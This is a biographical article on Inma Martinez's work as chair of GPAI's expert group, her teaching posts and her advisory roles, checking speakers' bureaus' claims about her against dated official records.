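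In her foreword, Martinez singled out the Academy, which was meant to teach the public about AI and teach specialists how to deploy it safely. The plan was to find good existing courses first, present them at events for teachers, workers, young people and citizens, and then commission material on neglected subjects, including five-minute YouTube videos. This order was sensible because there were already many introductions to AI online. But the proposal was still an outline, and it listed a team and funding among the things it needed.

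The workshop figures measure activity and satisfaction. They don't show whether any government changed anything as a result, which is the harder test for an organisation meant to put principles into practice. At New Delhi in December, the ministers applauded the expert group's contributions and commended the workshop. They also promised to adopt "relevant projects, in line with country-specific contexts and priorities", without committing to any particular project. Their praise is worth something because the experts were supposed to help them, but they were also judging their own organisation.

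The experts seem to have been content with Martinez as chair. By the time she wrote the foreword, they had confirmed her for another year without a contested vote.

### What she thought experts owed governments

Martinez told the forum in Kyoto that the experts "serve at the pleasure of the members" but were free to choose how to approach a problem. She saw their job as delivering things governments could use. Her slogan in the foreword is "real solutions for real problems beyond policy", and in Kyoto she praised one project for being an asset rather than another framework. This is an entrepreneur's view of public advice, and it suited GPAI's rules well. Shields had put more weight on the experts' independence and international standards.

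An obvious weakness of her approach is that a working prototype doesn't settle policy questions, such as whether a company must provide a detection tool and who pays if it fails. The members at the town hall had mostly asked questions of this kind.

She was much gloomier about the harms of AI than a typical keynote speaker. She wrote that "traditional" AI was still bringing extraordinary progress, while "advanced AI" had exponentially increased the technology's threatening effects. The harms she listed included inequality, bias, disregard for different cultures, misinformation on a huge scale and damage to young people's mental health on social platforms. Her division between the two is too neat, because bias and the worries about social media are older than ChatGPT. The systems that choose what teenagers see next are recommender systems, the technology on which she had built her early career.

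When an adviser to a British public body asked in Kyoto about AI in elections, Martinez called the risk to democracies one of the major problems with generative AI and said that several projects dealt with it. She described one, on data governance and human rights, and offered to discuss the rest after the session.

She also thought that both sides had an image problem. Citizens, she wrote, blamed governments for reacting too late and the AI community for building something that could put the world in "auto-destruction mode". She thought GPAI could answer both criticisms by showing concrete results. She didn't discuss in the foreword whether the second might be correct.

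### The OECD reporting framework

Premium Speakers makes a much larger claim about her part in the Hiroshima process. According to its biography of her, she "led" G7 work on AI safety that "has become the OECD HAIP reporting framework". The Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) framework is a public questionnaire in which companies describe how they manage the risks of their AI systems.

That account differs from the official records. On 30 October 2023 the G7 leaders (2023) welcomed a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI and asked their ministers to work with GPAI and the OECD on a wider policy framework, including joint projects. The reporting framework came later, under Italy's presidency in 2024. According to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), on the British government's website, a G7 working group of officials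 asked the OECD to find a way of monitoring the code. The group oversaw a draft, with input from experts in business, universities and civil society. Twenty organisations from ten countries tested it between July and September.

The OECD launched the finished framework on 7 February 2025. The OECD's *How the G7's new AI reporting framework could shape the future* (2025) lists 13 companies that had promised to take part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In May 2026 the OECD released a shorter version for smaller companies (OECD, 2026). These accounts credit the G7 and the OECD, and don't mention Martinez or any role for GPAI's expert group in drafting the framework.

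She may have been one of the experts who commented on the draft, but that would not be leading it. Speakers Associates, another bureau, claims more carefully that work she led at GPAI "fed into" the Hiroshima process. This is believable, because the G7 had asked for GPAI's help and the ministers at New Delhi acknowledged GPAI's contribution to the G7 leaders' statement. But that contribution came from an organisation of 150 experts, most of whom worked on projects that Martinez did not run.

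### The merger with the OECD

Until 2024, GPAI's reports carried a notice that it was a separate entity from the OECD, so biographies that call it a "G7/OECD" agency are wrong about the years when she was most active as chair. In July 2024, GPAI and the OECD combined their work on AI in what they called an integrated partnership and merged their expert communities, leaving no separate expert group for her to lead.

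Her last confirmed term was due to run until late 2024. It may have ended early with the merger, or she may have kept the title while the two groups combined. A biography for PostTrade 360°, a finance conference in Stockholm in September 2025, mentions that the experts had elected her chair but lists her current role at GPAI as leading a project on data governance. Her time as chair had almost certainly ended by then, since she would hardly have left out a more senior post she still held. Even under the old rules, a third and final term would have finished in late 2025, so pages that still call her chair in 2026 are out of date.

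## Teaching, and the posts she holds in 2026

Martinez has taught at universities alongside her advisory work, mostly as a visitor on other people's courses. By 2026 the bureaus were also advertising her work on trade, defence and foreign policy, but they are the only source for most of these newer roles.

### Imperial and University College London

Her longest academic connection is with the business school at Imperial College London. London Speaker Bureau Asia says she was a guest lecturer on three master's programmes: Management, Economics, and "Innovation, Entrepreneurship and Strategy".

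It is harder to say when she started. According to the bureau's biography, she had already spent "over ten years" teaching at Imperial and mentoring young scientists. The biography must date from spring 2021, because it mentions her GPAI appointment that March and describes her car-industry book, published in June, as unfinished. That would mean she started by 2011. Champions Speakers dates the guest lecturing to 2017. Gordon Poole applies the same "over ten years" to Imperial, University College London and Loyola University in Spain, so the figure may cover all her teaching. She could also have given occasional talks at Imperial for years before the school began inviting her regularly.

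The evidence that she taught at University College London is thinner. Gordon Poole and Thinking Heads' *Inma Martínez* both mention it, but neither names a course or a year. Champions Speakers leaves it out of a timeline that goes back to 1992 and includes some fairly minor posts. She may have given only a few guest lectures there, which would explain both the lack of detail and the omission.

A guest lecturer usually teaches a session or two on a course that someone else designed and marks. Business schools invite such people for what they have learned at work, so her literature degree was no obstacle. (The Org lists it as a master's from Valencia, while other accounts, including her own, mention a doctorate.)

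By 2026 Martinez had a more prestigious title at Imperial, Honorary Practice Fellow. "Honorary" usually means the university doesn't pay a salary, and "practice" usually means the person comes from a profession rather than academic research. A fellow has a continuing tie to the school, which a guest lecturer may not have. She probably received the title after November 2023, when GPAI's annual report still listed her as a guest lecturer.

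According to Premium Speakers, she teaches as a fellow and is "senior project lead" at the school's "Wicked" Labs, an innovation centre for "impossible problems". The name presumably comes from "wicked problem", a 1970s planning term for a problem, such as urban poverty, that people can't agree on how to define and never finally solve. The bureau doesn't name any project, so it is unclear whether leading projects there is a serious job or an occasional one.

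### The master's in AI at Loyola

Loyola gave her more responsibility, as director of its master's in AI. A programme director normally decides what a course covers and who teaches it, and answers to the university for its quality. Champions Speakers dates her appointment to 2022 and says she also taught on a master's in digital marketing that year. She had joined the university's council for cooperation with society by 2021.

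She was still the director in November 2023, when she signed the foreword to GPAI's annual report with that title. It is unclear whether or when she stopped. Speakers Academy writes that she "directs" the course, but the same biography calls her GPAI's current chair, so it is weak evidence that she still does. Premium Speakers leaves Loyola out of a biography it updated in 2026. She may have left by then, or the bureau may have thought Imperial would impress clients more.

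None of these biographies describes what the course taught. The published curriculum of Loyola's current official master's in AI is a poor guide to hers. According to BOE's *Resolución de 9 de octubre de 2025, de la Universidad Loyola Andalucía* (2025), the Spanish cabinet declared that degree official only on 23 September 2025, three years after Martinez became a director. Spanish universities can also award their own master's degrees without this approval, and hers was presumably one of those.

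### The World Trade Organization

Her newest listed post is at the World Trade Organization (WTO), the Geneva body where governments negotiate trade rules and settle trade disputes. Premium Speakers, a speakers' bureau, reports that she joined the WTO's Scientific and Technology Exchange Council in 2026 to provide expertise in AI, quantum technology and high-performance computing. A-Speakers, another bureau, also lists the post. Both link the council to the WTO's hub for digital trade and new technologies, but neither explains how the council works, how often it meets or who else belongs to it.

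The hub exists. ESCAP's *Advisory Group Artificial Intelligence*, a membership list from the UN's commission for Asia and the Pacific, includes a WTO counsellor who works at the hub. This makes the bureaus' account more believable, but it doesn't show that she has a seat on the council.

A council of outside experts attached to the hub would presumably advise the WTO's staff and have no say over the rules. The word "council" could easily mislead, because in the WTO it usually means a body of member governments, such as the Council for Trade in Goods.

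The WTO has good reason to want such advice. The WTO (2025) reported a marked increase in discussions of technology regulation in several of its committees and councils. It also published research finding that AI could increase trade by nearly 40% by 2040, given the right policies. Martinez's work on farming is relevant because AI helps to settle a trade dispute when a grower uses sensor data to prove to a European supermarket that fruit arrived in good condition. The Org also lists her on the advisory board of an "International Chair in Artificial Intelligence and Agriculture", but doesn't name the university or give a date.

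### Chatham House, NATO and Spain's Ministry of Defence

Chatham House is a policy institute in London that studies international affairs. Premium Speakers and A-Speakers both call Martinez a "full member". People can join by paying a subscription, so membership shows an interest in the subject and is not an official appointment. Champions Speakers lists her as a keynote speaker at the institute's 2023 conference on Europe's strategic choices, which is a better sign that Chatham House values her opinion.

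Both bureaus add that Chatham House regularly invites her to give "testimony" on technology and geopolitics. This probably means speaking at events rather than giving evidence to an official inquiry. A biography that AAE Speakers Bureau last updated in late 2025 uses an almost identical phrase for her comments to media outlets such as Bloomberg and the Financial Times. Someone seems to have reused the sentence and changed who invites her.

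The defence roles are the vaguest. Premium Speakers calls her an AI adviser to NATO in its heading, but in the text it claims only that she has "extended" her geopolitical experience to NATO and Spain's Ministry of Defence "in recent years". It gives no job title, department, subject or start date for either. That description could cover anything from a single lecture at a staff college to a long advisory contract. A-Speakers, whose biography has a whole section on geopolitics, mentions neither organisation. She may well have done some work for both, but "adviser to NATO" is too strong a description on this evidence.

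### Why so many pages still call her chair

Premium Speakers says on its page for Martinez that she "currently serves" as chair of GPAI's expert group and, further down, that she "was elected" chair. The page is recent enough to include her 2026 appointment at the WTO. The two statements are compatible, but they come from biographies of different ages.

The "currently serves" sentence is nearly identical to the one in Speakers Academy's biography, which describes her as director of the Loyola master's and doesn't mention the WTO. The "was elected" sentence matches the one in AAE's text from late 2025. Premium Speakers appears to have added newer paragraphs to its page without removing the old ones. The page also ends by calling her a guest lecturer at Imperial, several paragraphs after describing her as a fellow.

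Other pages have the same problem. Speakers Associates calls her chair in its "2026 Biography", though the heading above it describes her only as a member of the group. AAE's heading gives her the title of chair, but its text uses the past tense. Even GPAI's own undated profile still calls her chair. A recent date on a page shows that somebody edited it, but they may have changed only one line.

The annual report of November 2023 is much better evidence than any number of undated pages in the present tense, especially when those pages copy from one another. The report has a date and gives the length of her new term as "one more year", which takes her to late 2024. By then, GPAI had merged its experts with the OECD's.

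She may still belong to the OECD's merged expert community. The latest good evidence is the September 2025 conference biography, which described her as leading a GPAI project on data governance. Premium Speakers' heading also calls her an adviser to "G7/OECD AI", but the page still lists her as chair, so it isn't a reliable guide to her current duties there.

A-Speakers' entry for Spain's AI advisory council is out of date too. It places the council at the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation, which the government split up in late 2023.

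### Safety, trade and the "global race"

Martinez's recent views are easiest to find in the bureaus' advertisements for her talks. These are written to sell, so they give her conclusions but leave out most of her reasoning.

The subjects of Martinez's talks have changed a good deal. In 2021, London Speaker Bureau Asia offered talks on electric transport, the circular economy and "the end of money". Premium Speakers' current list starts with agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves), quantum technology and "the global race in digital leadership".

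Her talk on the future of work has changed the least. Thinking Heads summarises it as predicting that machines will take over routine, measurable tasks and people will move towards emotional intelligence and creativity. Her 2021 talks already included a version of this, which was a common view then. The prediction has held up badly, because generative AI is good at writing and illustration, which were expected to remain human work.

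According to A-Speakers, Martinez believes strong governance helps innovation by giving businesses, governments and citizens confidence in AI. This is plausible when the buyer bears the risk. A hospital may hesitate to buy a diagnostic system if nobody can explain what data went into it, so a rule requiring sellers to explain this could help the better ones.

The argument is weaker when someone else bears the risk. A bank can be confident in software that wrongly turns down loan applicants, and fixing it may cost the bank money. There may still be an excellent case for making the bank fix it, because the applicants deserve fair treatment whether or not innovation benefits. Several of the harms that worried Martinez in 2023, such as misinformation and damage to teenagers' mental health, are of this kind. The bureau's summary doesn't mention them, perhaps because it is written for companies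 that want to hire a speaker.

Her talk "AI 2026: Reality vs. Hype" is billed as helping small and large companies tell real competitive assets from "market noise". A-Speakers lists geopolitics, trade, finance and technical advances among its subjects. She has made a similar complaint about governments, and her earlier work with them gives it some weight. In an undated interview with IESE Insight, a Spanish business school's publication, reposted in BCC Speakers' *Inma Martínez*, she said industry generally understood what AI could automate because it had dealt with automation for years. Officials sometimes gave her the sense that they had "just read a McKinsey report on their way up in the elevator", while others treated AI as just another piece of software.

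The theme of the "global race" also appears in her 2023 foreword, where she told GPAI's members that advanced AI had become "a competitive attribute both commercially and geopolitically" and predicted that this would create "tectonic forces" in 2024. She wanted the experts to watch for such changes and warn governments quickly.

This is in tension with the cooperation she was promoting at GPAI. A government that thinks it is in a race has less reason to share its best work, including work on safety, unless it believes a rival's accident would hurt it too. Martinez said in 2023 that governments and experts could work together on practical projects for the common good. That is easiest with something like a farming website, which a government loses little by sharing, and much harder with the advanced systems she expected states to compete over.
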